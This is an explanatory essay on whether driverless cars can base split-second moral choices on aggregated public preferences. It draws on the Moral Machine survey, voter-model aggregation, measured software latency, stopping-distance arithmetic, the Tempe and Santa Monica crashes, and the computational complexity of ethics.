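# Moral decisions under time limits in autonomous systems, and why they cannot consult everyone's preferences

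## The problem of making moral choices against a deadline

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without waiting for a person's instruction. It may sometimes have only a fraction of a second to choose between actions that put different people at risk. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what makes such a choice right, but they have not produced rules that an engineer could simply program. Some computer scientists have therefore proposed that the machine should follow the public's preferences. The machine has too little time to consult so many people, and this constraint has shaped the systems these scientists designed.

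The usual illustration is a car whose brakes fail. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes one with three passengers, including a girl. If the car stays on course, it will hit a wall and all three will die. If it swerves, they will survive, but it will kill a man, an athlete who has ignored a red light to cross the road, and the dog he has with him.

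### Alternatives, profiles and voting rules

The car has two alternatives, staying on course and swerving. A computer can compare alternatives only if someone has put them into numbers, so designers describe each one by a list of numbers called features. For staying on course, which means hitting the wall, the list might record three passengers as victims, one of them a girl. For swerving, it would record pedestrians, an illegal crossing, one male athlete and one dog. Whatever the list leaves out cannot affect the decision. If no feature stands for the probability of death, the system treats a certain death and a slight risk of death as the same.

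Suppose now that the car could take a third path, along the side of a parked lorry, that would kill two of the passengers. Five people have a say in the choice. Three want the fewest human deaths, so they rank swerving first, the lorry second and the wall last. The other two want the car to avoid hitting anyone outside it whenever possible, so they rank the lorry first, the wall second and swerving last. Together, these five rankings are called the preference profile.

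A voting rule is a procedure that turns a preference profile into one collective choice. Different rules can produce different choices from the same profile. Plurality counts only first places, so here it selects swerving by three votes to two. Under the Borda count, each voter gives an alternative one point for every alternative ranked below it. Swerving then gets six points, the lorry seven and the wall two, so the Borda count selects the lorry.

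Nobody could gather even five rankings after the brakes had failed. But people can answer questions about imaginary emergencies months in advance, and a computer can then process their answers for days. Computer scientists call the period when the system is operating and must act *runtime*, and any time before that *offline*. Some offline preparation is unavoidable, whether or not one favors voting. Huang (2019) points out in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* that by the time an accident happens, the software already contains some way of making the decision, whether programmers wrote it or machine learning produced it. Designers can still choose how much information about individual people's preferences the car can use when it has to act.

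### The Moral Machine

The best-known record of such preferences comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened on 23 June 2016. In *Inside the Moral Machine*, Awad and Dsouza recall that they built it only as a companion survey to a paper on driverless cars published the same day, and that it crashed half an hour after launch. Each screen shows a car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, which differ in which of two groups of characters dies. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer.

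In *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), software generates dilemmas in sessions of 13. Each dilemma is a choice between the lives of two groups of one to five characters. Twelve of the dilemmas test six dimensions, with two for each: gender, age, physical fitness, social status, species, and the number of characters. The thirteenth is entirely random. The software also varies whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and which group dies if the car does nothing. About 26 million different dilemmas are possible, so a visitor will almost never see the same one twice.

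The site eventually collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues report in their manuscript that over 2.3 million people made these decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues used a smaller set of 18,254,285 pairwise choices from 1,303,778 respondents, an average of about 14 each, or little more than a single session. They describe each alternative with 22 features. One gives the victims' relation to the car, one gives the legality of their crossing, and the other 20 count the characters of each type, such as pregnant women, female doctors or dogs. They also added a derived feature, the total number of characters, which counts a dog the same as a man.

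This survey is enormous, but its respondents selected themselves, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the answers as the final word on what societies prefer. The dilemmas also leave out the uncertainty of a real crash. Respondents knew for certain who was a child, who was an adult, and who would die, which Awad and colleagues call technologically unrealistic.

### From millions of answers to one decision

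Noothigattu and colleagues get from these answers to a decision in four steps. First, they elicit people's preferences by asking them to choose between pairs of alternatives. Second, they use each person's answers to learn a voter model, a formula that gives each feature a weight and predicts how that person would rank alternatives he or she has never seen. In an example from *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), one person's weights favour sacrificing pedestrians and another's favour sacrificing passengers, but both people put a negative weight on the number of lives lost. Third, they average the weights to get a summary model, a single formula that stands in for all the voter models. These three steps happen offline. Only the fourth happens at runtime, when the car applies the summary model to the alternatives in front of it and takes the one that a voting rule would select.

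The summary model is optional. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes the general approach, virtual democracy, as a vote among models of the voters instead of the voters themselves. Without the summary model, the system predicts how every voter would rank the alternatives and then counts those rankings as votes. Noothigattu and colleagues added the summary model between the voters and the decision to make the process faster.

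### The argument from lack of time

Their reasoning takes up only a few lines. In an emergency, they write, the car would have just a split second to decide, and "aggregating information from millions of voters in real time will not do". Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system must act within a short time.
2. Its choice should reflect everyone's preferences.
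3. Consulting everyone takes longer than the time available.
4. So a smaller stand-in, prepared offline, must decide.

Premises 1 and 3 are claims about durations, which measurement could in principle settle, but premise 2 is a moral claim. Noothigattu and colleagues support it by noting that there is no agreed, formal statement of the correct ethical principles. They suggest that an aggregate of people's opinions can serve in its place. Their project page, MIT Media Lab's *A voting-based system for ethical decision making*, describes the ideal they are trying to approximate, which is to ask each of the 1.3 million voters for their opinions and combine the answers fairly. "Everyone" here means the visitors to one website, so a pedestrian who has never heard of the Moral Machine has no vote.

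Premise 3 can be read in two ways. If consulting everyone means asking living people, the premise is true and will stay true, because no advance in computing will let a person read and answer a question in a split second. If it means running everyone's voter model, whether the premise holds depends on the hardware, the number of voters and the voting rule. Kahng and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original system, use the second reading. They write that with 1.3 million voters and split-second decisions, the designers could not practically consult the individual voter models at runtime. They add that using the summary instead may significantly reduce accuracy. Their own project, which allocates donated food among charities, has few voters and no urgent decisions, so they let the individual models vote.

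The conclusion leaves open what kind of stand-in should decide, and an average of voter models is one of several candidates. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, train a neural network offline on people's judgments of which of two manoeuvres is more ethical. The network is designed to take over from the ordinary driving software only when braking cannot prevent a collision, and it then chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. The study is tiny, with 200 scenarios and two raters, but it illustrates how a stand-in carries the preferences of whoever supplied its data. The researchers wanted one version of the network to minimise casualties, but it picked the casualty-minimising action in only 42.5 percent of the test scenarios. They attribute this to the raters, who tended to reward self-sacrifice.

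A stand-in for a full vote could rule out unacceptable options without picking the winner. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies methods for a population to decide which options are unacceptable, leaving the choice among the rest to a later process. An option might be ruled out because too few people accept it, or because it would disproportionately harm a minority. For a car, that would mean using many people's answers to exclude some manoeuvres long before any emergency, rather than trying to reproduce a full vote during one.

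### When the method applies

Noothigattu and colleagues restrict their voting method to cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and no legal constraint determines what to do. A car that can still stop or steer into an empty lane does not use the vote. They also hope to build ethical and legal principles into the system over time, so that the vote would become a fallback for situations the principles don't resolve.

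Awad and colleagues say it is extremely hard to estimate how often such dilemmas occur, because drivers who die in crashes cannot report whether they faced one and survivors may not have noticed. Some engineers doubt that these dilemmas deserve much attention. One machine-learning researcher told the website's builders that the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle behind these scenarios, "wasn't critical even for trolleys". Awad and colleagues reply that people need to agree on a solution beforehand, however rare the cases are.

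Ariel Procaccia, one of the voting system's designers, told The Outline in *What would the average human do?* that the system was a proof of concept and not ready for deployment. Awad and Dsouza, who built the website and also worked on the voting system, write that they were not prescribing the use of Moral Machine data to train real vehicles. They wanted to start a public conversation about what people expect of self-driving cars. The fairest reading of the argument from lack of time is therefore that it supports a certain design if anyone decides to automate these choices by vote.

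### Computing time, missing data and legitimacy

Lack of time is only one of the obstacles to basing a car's decision on everyone's preferences. Even if an accurate voter model existed for every person, running them all and combining their rankings might take longer than the emergency allows. The data are also incomplete, because each respondent judged about 14 of some 26 million dilemmas and most of the world's people judged none. The true preference profile for the case at hand is therefore not recorded anywhere. Even with complete preferences and an instant count, people could still dispute the legitimacy of letting those preferences decide who gets hurt.

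A faster processor helps with computing time but not with the other two. The shortage of data affects even research that faces no deadline. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) notes that models of individual Moral Machine respondents have low accuracy, because 13 comparisons per person are too few to learn from. Its experiment uses whole countries as voters instead of individuals.

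The dispute over legitimacy is about what people prefer. When The Outline asked Procaccia what the system would do if it had to kill either a homeless person or someone who was not homeless, he said it would kill the homeless person. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, objected in the same article that crowdsourcing makes a machine ethical or unethical only "in the same way that large numbers of people are ethical or unethical". Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had gone further in 2017 and ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, explains in the Technical University of Munich interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that human dignity is inviolable, so a car should not decide by a person's age, physical condition or sex. Moral Machine respondents disagreed with the commission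 about age, and Awad and colleagues found that the probability of sparing a character was 49 percentage points higher for the young than for the old. Even if a car could poll all of those respondents in a microsecond, it would still be acting on a preference that the German commission wants to forbid.

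## How much time a vehicle has to decide

The argument from lack of time relies on the phrase "split second", but Noothigattu and colleagues do not say how long that is. It could mean the planning cycle, the latency or the time to collision. The planning cycle is the interval at which the driving software revises its plan, which it does many times a second even on an empty road. Latency is the delay between a sensor reading and the action based on it. The time to collision is how long the car would take to hit something if it kept its present course and speed. At a given moment, a car might have a planning cycle of a tenth of a second, a latency of half a second and a time to collision of three seconds.

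Premise 1 is about the time budget, the longest the system can take from sensing to acting without making the outcome worse. The budget depends on the time to collision and on how long the car needs to brake or swerve, and ordinary latency uses up part of it before any moral question arises. The budget can be longer than one planning cycle. Software that replans every tenth of a second could follow its existing plan for several cycles while it works on a hard choice, as long as it finishes while the better alternatives are still physically possible.

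### From sensor to actuator

Autoware, an open-source self-driving software package, shows where latency comes from. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes one representative configuration. Its sensors, including lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, feed two parallel chains of computation. Localization works out where the car is, with a deadline of 20 milliseconds (ms). Perception, driven by a 100 ms timer, detects and tracks objects around the car. Both feed planning, which chooses a path. Control, on a 30 ms timer, then turns the path into commands for the actuators, which steer and brake the car.

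These numbers can't be added together to get the latency, because the localization deadline limits how long a piece of work may take, while the timers only set how often work starts. A 100 ms timer produces ten updates a second, but each update can take several hundred milliseconds to pass through the chain, just as a factory can finish a car every minute although each car takes a day to build. Timers also add some delay, because an object that appears just after one update has to wait for the next.

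Engineers also cannot promise that every deadline will hold. Yano and Azumi explain that running times vary with the number of objects, the density of the laser points and competition between programs for the same hardware. The software is therefore likely to be slow on a crowded street, which is also where a choice between people is most likely to arise. Yano and Azumi conclude that nobody can rule out rare missed deadlines, so cars also have a prepared emergency stop, called a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

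### Measured latency

*A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He, Chen and Shi, 2025) reports that Autoware, running on a full-size autonomous vehicle with a lidar and seven cameras, took a mean of 521.91 ms to get from perception to decision. Message passing accounted for 369.45 ms of that. It involves converting data into a standard format, copying it from one program to another and converting it back.

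| Stage | Mean time (ms) | Message passing (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing of sensor data | 90.8 | 75.9 |
| Localization | 31.0 | 12.1 |
| Perception | 280.9 | 168.9 |
| Planning | 119.2 | 112.5 |
| Total | 521.9 | 369.5 |

A moral choice would be part of planning. Without message passing, planning takes less than 7 ms on average. A vote that needed 50 ms would make the planning computation about eight times as long, but it would lengthen the whole chain by only a tenth. Whether a vote among millions of voter models could finish in 50 ms depends on how much computation it takes to count the votes.

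The average doesn't show how long the slowest runs take. He and colleagues report a 99th percentile of about 1,037 ms, which would mean that one decision in a hundred takes longer than a second. But that figure is exactly the sum of the four stages' separate 99th percentiles, so it probably overstates the delay unless the stages tend to be slow at the same time. On the other hand, the measurements leave out how long the sensors take to capture the scene and the brakes or steering take to respond, so the full latency is longer than the table suggests.

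He and colleagues also built a faster way to pass messages, in which one program writes sensor data into shared memory in the form the next program needs. New data overwrites old data, so nothing queues. They calculate that this would cut the mean time from 521.91 ms to 290.26 ms. On the vehicle itself, they replaced message passing only for localization, which then produced 9.5 position estimates a second instead of 7.5. The rest of the saving is a projection from the measured delay of each link. If the projection is right, faster message passing would free about 230 ms without simplifying the decision.

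### How much delay driving can tolerate

Delay also harms a car that faces no dilemma. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a neural network that turns images from a single camera directly into driving commands. They delayed each new command by up to 200 ms, during which the car kept following the previous one. Each version of the network drove 12 runs at each delay, covering two routes in each of two simulated towns at three traffic densities.

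With delays of up to 100 ms, every version finished at least 11 of its 12 runs and collided in no more than three. At 150 ms collisions rose sharply, and one version finished 11 runs but collided in seven of them. At 200 ms no version finished more than one run, and every version collided in at least ten.

Twelve runs are enough to show a collapse this large, but too few to determine exactly where between 150 and 200 ms it happens. The cause is also uncertain, because for delays of 100 ms and above, Weng and Yun lengthened the interval between commands to match the delay, so the network acted less often as well as later. The threshold also cannot apply to every car, since the Autoware vehicle runs with a mean latency above 500 ms. Autoware can probably tolerate a longer delay because it plans a path ahead, which a faster control loop then follows, whereas the simulated network steers directly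 from an old image.

For a voting system, the experiment mainly suggests a risk in making routine commands wait for a vote. If counting votes delayed every routine command by 100 ms, the car could cause the emergencies the vote was meant to resolve.

### Stopping distance and the time budget

Weng and Yun also give a standard formula for the distance a car needs to stop:

d = v²/(2a) + vL

Here v is the speed, a is the car's maximum deceleration and L is the latency. The term v²/(2a) is the braking distance, and vL is the distance the car travels at full speed before the brakes act. At 17.9 m/s (40 miles per hour) and a deceleration of 7 m/s², braking takes 22.9 metres whatever the latency. The table adds the effect of a 0.1-second delay, of Autoware's mean latency, and of a 4.9-second delay taken from a test of general-purpose AI models.

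| Latency (s) | Distance before braking (m) | Total stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 24.7 |
| 0.52 | 9.3 | 32.2 |
| 4.9 | 87.7 | 110.6 |

By the same formula, a car can stop in time for someone standing D metres ahead only if L is at most D/v − v/(2a). Here D/v is the time to collision, and v/(2a) is the part of that time needed for braking, which is 1.28 seconds at this speed. For a person 50 metres ahead, the time to collision is 2.79 seconds, so the system has 1.51 seconds to sense, decide and act. At 30 metres it has only 0.40 seconds, and a car with a latency of 0.52 seconds would hit the person at about 5.5 m/s. If the person is closer than 22.9 metres, the car cannot stop in time even if it reacts instantly.

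The car uses the vote only as a last resort, when it no longer has time to stop, so the vote has to fit into the time in which steering can still change who gets hurt. Suppose the brakes have failed, as in the Moral Machine. Moving the car 2 metres sideways at a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s² takes one second, even if the steering responds at once. A car two seconds from a collision would then have one second for everything else. Autoware's mean latency would leave a little under half a second of that for a vote. If the collision were 1.5 seconds away, there would be no time for a vote.

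### General-purpose models at the wheel

A general-purpose AI model, the kind used in chatbots, could in principle reason about a dilemma that no designer had foreseen, but it would have to do so in time. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four such models drove a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in an empty car park in September 2026. The models received camera images and chose the steering, speed and duration of each movement. While a model worked out the next command, the car kept following the current one until it expired. A safety driver kept a foot over the brake, and the car never reached 3 m/s.

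Ramabadran and colleagues measured how long each model took to issue a motion command after its previous request to the car's software. The median was 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.5 for Grok 4.6 and 22.2 for Claude Fable 5.1. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, reaching the finish area in 4 minutes and 44 seconds on its second attempt. The researchers expect a person to drive the same course in well under a minute.

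Each model had one trial of up to three attempts, at medium reasoning effort and inside a particular agent application, so these times apply to those setups and another setting might be faster. Even so, 4.9 seconds is a low estimate of the delay to use in the stopping-distance formula, because it leaves out the car's response time and the extra requests the model made to look at the road. GPT-6 Astra's motion commands came 10 to 12 seconds apart. At 17.9 m/s, the car would travel almost 88 metres in the 4.9 seconds alone, before it began to brake.

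The models' slow answers were only part of the difficulty. Eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first turn, where the models misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on, and quicker answers would not have corrected that mistake.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that a car can have several seconds to decide and still run out of time. On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events from the car's data. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), with speeds converted to metres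 per second.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (m/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 19.8 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 | 19.9 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary. |
| 4.2 | 20.0 | The classification changes to a vehicle, still stationary. |
| 3.9 | 20.0 | The software predicts that this "vehicle" will drive along the next lane. |
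| 3.8 to 2.7 | 20.0 | The classification switches back and forth between vehicle and unknown object. |
| 2.6 | 19.9 | The classification changes to a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | 19.6 | It changes to an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around it. |
| 1.2 | 19.3 | It changes to a bicycle fully in the car's path. Steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second suppression of braking begins. |
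| 0.2 | 18.1 | The suppression ends. An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | 17.4 | The operator takes the steering wheel. |

The car had enough time when it first detected her. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 metres away. Stopping from its speed at that moment takes 29 metres when braking at 7 m/s², which leaves about 2.3 seconds to decide, more than four times Autoware's mean latency. The software did not use that time because it had not recognised the danger. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her tracking history, which showed that she was moving across the road. It also was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

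The software took 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds to predict a collision. By then, going by the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and needed almost 27 metres to stop if it braked at 7 m/s². The software then suppressed braking for another second, as Uber had designed it to do in an emergency, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Only the operator could end this delay early, by taking over. Uber's engineers had added it because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. They had also capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and decided that, if this could not prevent a crash, the car should sound an alarm and slow gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the software predicted the collision, and the brakes had responded instantly, the impact speed would have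 been roughly 8 m/s instead of 17.4 m/s.

Volvo later simulated what the car's factory-fitted emergency braking would have done. Uber's system switched this off whenever the car drove itself, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In the simulation, the Volvo system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, the car avoided her without stopping completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, braking reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

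Computing speed therefore did not limit the car in Tempe. Its log contains revised predictions a tenth of a second apart, but none of them put the pedestrian in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's poor management of safety risks as a contributing factor. A voting system attached to this software would have had no dilemma to vote on until 1.2 seconds before impact, and the features it used would then have described a bicycle instead of a woman walking.

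### A child in Santa Monica

Sometimes the danger appears late. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child got out of a car in a queue and quickly crossed the road between that car and the stopped vehicle in front of it. The child reported minor injuries. Waymo said its system detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the collision (Insurance Journal, 2026).

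Neither account says how long the child was in view before the car began to brake, and the NTSB is still investigating the cause. But the reported speeds show how much a small delay can matter. If the car braked at a steady 7 m/s² and hit the child at 6 miles per hour (2.7 m/s), it needed only another half a metre to stop, and braking 0.07 seconds earlier would have prevented the collision. A vote that delayed braking by a tenth of a second would have raised the impact speed to about 4.2 m/s.

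## What it costs to consult everyone at the moment of choice

Premise 3 of the argument from lack of time is that consulting everyone takes longer than the time available. A car with failed brakes, two seconds from a collision, would have a little under half a second for a vote. Whether that is enough depends on how the car consults everyone. It could ask living people, collect votes over a network, run a stored model of each person, or have a language model play each person in turn. The slowest kind of model would take hundreds of thousands of times as long as the fastest.

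Noothigattu and colleagues write that working through the preferences of 1.3 million voters would take "an extremely long time", but they give no running times. The times below are calculated from the size of their dataset, not measured. They assume a computer like Nvidia's Thor, a chip for driverless cars and robots. According to Nvidia's published figures, Thor can read about 273 gigabytes a second from memory and perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Voter models normally use 32-bit numbers, which are slower to process, so for these the calculations assume only one trillion operations a second.

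### Living people and network connections

Premise 3 is true of living people. Just pressing a button when a light comes on takes about a quarter of a second, and most of the 1.3 million people would be asleep, at work or away from a screen.

Distance also adds delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so sending a question to the far side of the world and getting an answer back takes at least 0.2 seconds. The Moral Machine had visitors from almost every country, and a car that waited to hear from all of them would lose nearly half of its time to signal travel, even if they answered instantly.

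A network could also connect the car to voter models instead of people. Downloading all the models during the emergency would take too long, since they total about 120 megabytes, or almost ten seconds of data at 100 megabits a second. But a nearby server could hold the models, receive a description of the alternatives and send back only the winner. Ten alternatives with 23 features each fit into less than a kilobyte, and the exchange might take some tens of milliseconds on a good connection. A car that lost its connection, in a tunnel for example, would get no answer, so it would still need some way of deciding on board.

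### The number of possible rankings

Noothigattu and colleagues were concerned with a different difficulty, the size of the preference profile. One way to write down a profile is to list every possible ranking with the share of voters who hold it. With m alternatives there are m! rankings (m factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to m), because any of the m can come first, any of the remaining m − 1 second, and so on. Three alternatives have 6 rankings, five have 120, ten have 3,628,800, and fifteen have about 1.3 trillion.

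There are so many rankings to count because the voter models are uncertain. Noothigattu and colleagues use the Thurstone–Mosteller model, in which a person's value for each alternative is a fixed amount, determined by the person's weights and the alternative's features, plus normally distributed noise. Because of the noise, the person might rank the alternatives in any order, though some orders are much more likely than others. Each voter therefore contributes a probability for each of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. In an ordinary election, 1.3 million people would each hand in one ranking, so there would be at most 1.3 million different rankings to count, however many are possible.

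Each of those probabilities also takes a lot of computation. To find the chance of one complete ranking of ten alternatives, a computer has to account for the noise in all ten values at once, which Noothigattu and colleagues warn may be hard. The full profile for 1,303,778 voters would need 4.7 trillion such probabilities. Even if each took just 1,000 operations, a car performing a trillion operations a second would need about 79 minutes to compute them all.

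Even to check their summary model against the voters, the researchers estimated the full profile by sampling rather than building it. The computer picked a voter at random, added random noise to that voter's value for each alternative, and sorted the alternatives by the result. It repeated this many times and then applied the Borda count to the rankings. The researchers describe this method as "still too expensive to use in real time".

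### Counting Borda points without the list

For the Borda count, however, a computer needs neither the full list nor a sample. An alternative's expected points from one voter are the sum of its chances of beating each of the others, so the order of the others among themselves makes no difference.

In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, those chances have a simple formula. If β is the list of a voter's weights, and a and b are the lists of features of two alternatives, then the probability that the voter prefers a to b is

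P(a beats b) = Φ(β·(a − b))

Here β·(a − b) is the sum of each weight times the difference in the corresponding feature. Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns that sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 1 gives about 0.84.

For example, a voter might assign fixed values of 0.8 to the car swerving, 0.3 to scraping along the lorry and −0.7 to hitting the wall. The voter prefers swerving to scraping the lorry with probability Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69, swerving to hitting the wall with probability Φ(1.5) ≈ 0.93, and scraping the lorry to hitting the wall with probability Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. Swerving therefore gets 0.69 + 0.93 = 1.62 expected points, the lorry gets 0.31 + 0.84 = 1.15, and the wall gets 0.07 + 0.16 = 0.23. Adding these points over all voters gives the exact totals, which sampling only approximates.

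Ten alternatives form 45 pairs, so each voter requires 45 values of Φ instead of 3,628,800 probabilities. The system must also compute the fixed values. With 23 weights for each of 1,303,778 voters, that takes about 30 million multiplications per alternative, or 300 million for ten, and about as many additions. At four bytes per weight, the models occupy 120 megabytes, which the chip can read in less than half a millisecond. The 59 million values of Φ might take 20 operations each, which brings the total to about 1.8 billion operations, or roughly 2 milliseconds.

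The summary model needs far less computation. It has only one list of 23 weights, so ten alternatives take 230 multiplications. But replacing the 2 ms calculation would save a car less than 2 ms, while the whole chain from perception to decision took about 520 ms on the Autoware vehicle. The driving software would be using the same chip, but even if the vote got only a tenth of the chip's capacity, it would take about 20 ms, still a small part of the total.

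A design that ignores the noise would need even less computation. Each voter model would produce one predicted ranking, as in the food-donation project of Kahng and colleagues. The computer would sort ten numbers per voter and would not need Φ.

### More people and more alternatives

The computation needed for the vote grows in proportion to the number of voters, so including a whole country or the whole world, instead of only the Moral Machine's visitors, increases it greatly. The number of alternatives matters more, because the number of pairs grows roughly with its square. The table uses the same assumptions as before.

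| Voters | Alternatives | Memory for the models | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 10 | 120 MB | 2 ms |
| 1.3 million | 100 | 120 MB | 135 ms |
| 80 million | 10 | 7.4 GB | 110 ms |
| 8 billion | 10 | 736 GB | 11 s |

A vote of everyone in a country the size of Germany would fit into the half second if the car had enough memory and its chip free for the task. A vote of all humanity would take too long, and the models would not fit into the car's memory. Putting a hundred alternatives to a whole country would also take too long, at about eight seconds, but the car could first shorten the list, for example by dropping any manoeuvre that is worse than another for everybody at risk.

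### Language models as voters

A weighted sum of 23 features captures a person's moral views only crudely. It can't represent someone who thinks age matters among passengers but not among pedestrians, unless the designers add a feature for that combination. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could read a description of the person and the emergency and predict what that person would choose. It could also consider details that the designers hadn't made into features.

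Simulating each person with a language model takes much more computation. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and needs about two operations per token for each of its parameters, the numbers it has learned. With a small model of a billion parameters and 500 tokens to describe the person and the emergency, simulating one person takes a trillion operations, and simulating 1.3 million people takes 1.3 billion billion. Even at the chip's full advertised speed of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the vote would take about 22 minutes.

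Preparation can shorten the vote, but not by enough. The computer could process the descriptions of the people offline and store the results, though this would take an enormous amount of memory. Even if each simulated person then had to process only one more token during the emergency, the vote would take 2.6 seconds. Without such preparation, the chip could simulate about 500 people in half a second, so the car could consult only a sample.

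Larger models would be proportionally slower. Even the fastest model that drove the Toyota took about ten times as long for one command as the car has for the entire vote.

There are two ways to avoid the delay, and both replace the individual voters at runtime with something simpler. The car could use a language model as a summary model by asking it a single question, such as which manoeuvre most people would choose. Or designers could have language models answer thousands of questions offline and fit a linear voter model to each simulated person's answers. That vote would take 2 ms again, but it would lose whatever the linear formula can't express.

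### How far premise 3 holds

The next table compares the costs for the same 1.3 million voters and ten alternatives.

| Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Asking the people themselves | Many seconds at best |
| Working out the probability of every ranking | 79 minutes |
| Simulating each person with a small language model | 22 minutes |
| Downloading linear voter models at 100 megabits a second | 10 seconds |
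| Running stored linear voter models with the Borda count | 2 ms |
| Applying the summary model | Less than 0.001 ms |

Premise 3 is true of living people, of language models and of any method that needs the full list of rankings. It appears to be false of stored linear models, as long as the car has about ten alternatives and there are millions of voters. This is a problem for the original argument, because Noothigattu and colleagues built linear models of 1.3 million people. By this estimate, the designers could have consulted those models at runtime, contrary to what Kahng and colleagues wrote. Newer hardware is not the main reason, since a computer that read its memory at a tenth of Thor's speed would still read all the weights in under 5 ms.

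The researchers thought otherwise because they wanted a method that would work for almost any reasonable voting rule, and a rule can in principle depend on every detail of the profile. The shortcut works for the Borda count because that rule depends only on how pairs of alternatives compare. Plurality depends on how often each alternative comes first, which takes more computation to find in the Thurstone–Mosteller model, though still far less than working through the full list.

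### Moral problems that outgrow the computer

The estimates so far concern one kind of decision on one kind of chip. A more general version of premise 3 would be that moral problems are too hard for any computer to solve in time. Stenseke (2022) raised this concern about self-driving vehicles, where the time an ethical algorithm takes could have dire consequences when the vehicle is trying to avoid a collision. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, develops the concern using complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input.

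Complexity theorists measure a computation in steps rather than seconds, because the time depends on the machine. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The Borda count runs in polynomial time, since doubling the number of alternatives roughly quadruples the work. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps does not, because each extra item doubles the work. Most theorists call a problem tractable if some polynomial-time algorithm solves it.

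The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe P and NP are different, in which case no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

Stenseke begins with a machine that has a perfect oracle, which gives the moral value of any action's outcome in one step. Choosing the best of n actions then takes only n questions. But a machine can often combine actions, and the value of a combination may not equal the sum of the values of its parts. If the machine can combine any of the n actions, it has to consider 2ⁿ − 1 plans. If the order of the actions also matters, four actions allow 64 plans and ten allow 9,864,100.

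Real machines have no oracle, so they must predict the consequences themselves. Stenseke collects results showing that reasoning with probabilities is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), even when approximate answers are enough. Some forms of planning with only partial information about the world are undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Stenseke finds similar obstacles to following rules and learning from experience, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

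Stenseke concentrates on exact solutions partly because letting a car settle for a good approximation raises a moral question of its own. If the best plan has a moral value of 100 and a fast algorithm guarantees only 50, someone has to justify why 50 is acceptable.

Stenseke concludes from these results that tractability constrains moral behaviour, problem-solving and thinking. He calls this the Moral Tractability Thesis and proposes using it as a standard for moral theories. If a theory requires calculations that an agent cannot carry out, the theory should require less. If consulting everyone were intractable for the car, the thesis would be a reason to weaken premise 2, which requires the car's choice to reflect everyone's preferences.

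The vote is tractable by Stenseke's definition, because with linear models and the Borda count, the work grows in proportion to the number of voters and roughly with the square of the number of alternatives. But a tractable vote can still be too slow for the car, since a vote of eight billion people takes 11 seconds. Stenseke notes that a running time of n¹⁰⁰ counts as tractable although it is useless in practice, and that an intractable problem may be harmless if the input stays small. He adds that a complexity analysis of a car's moral competence offers little insight unless it considers what that particular car can do.

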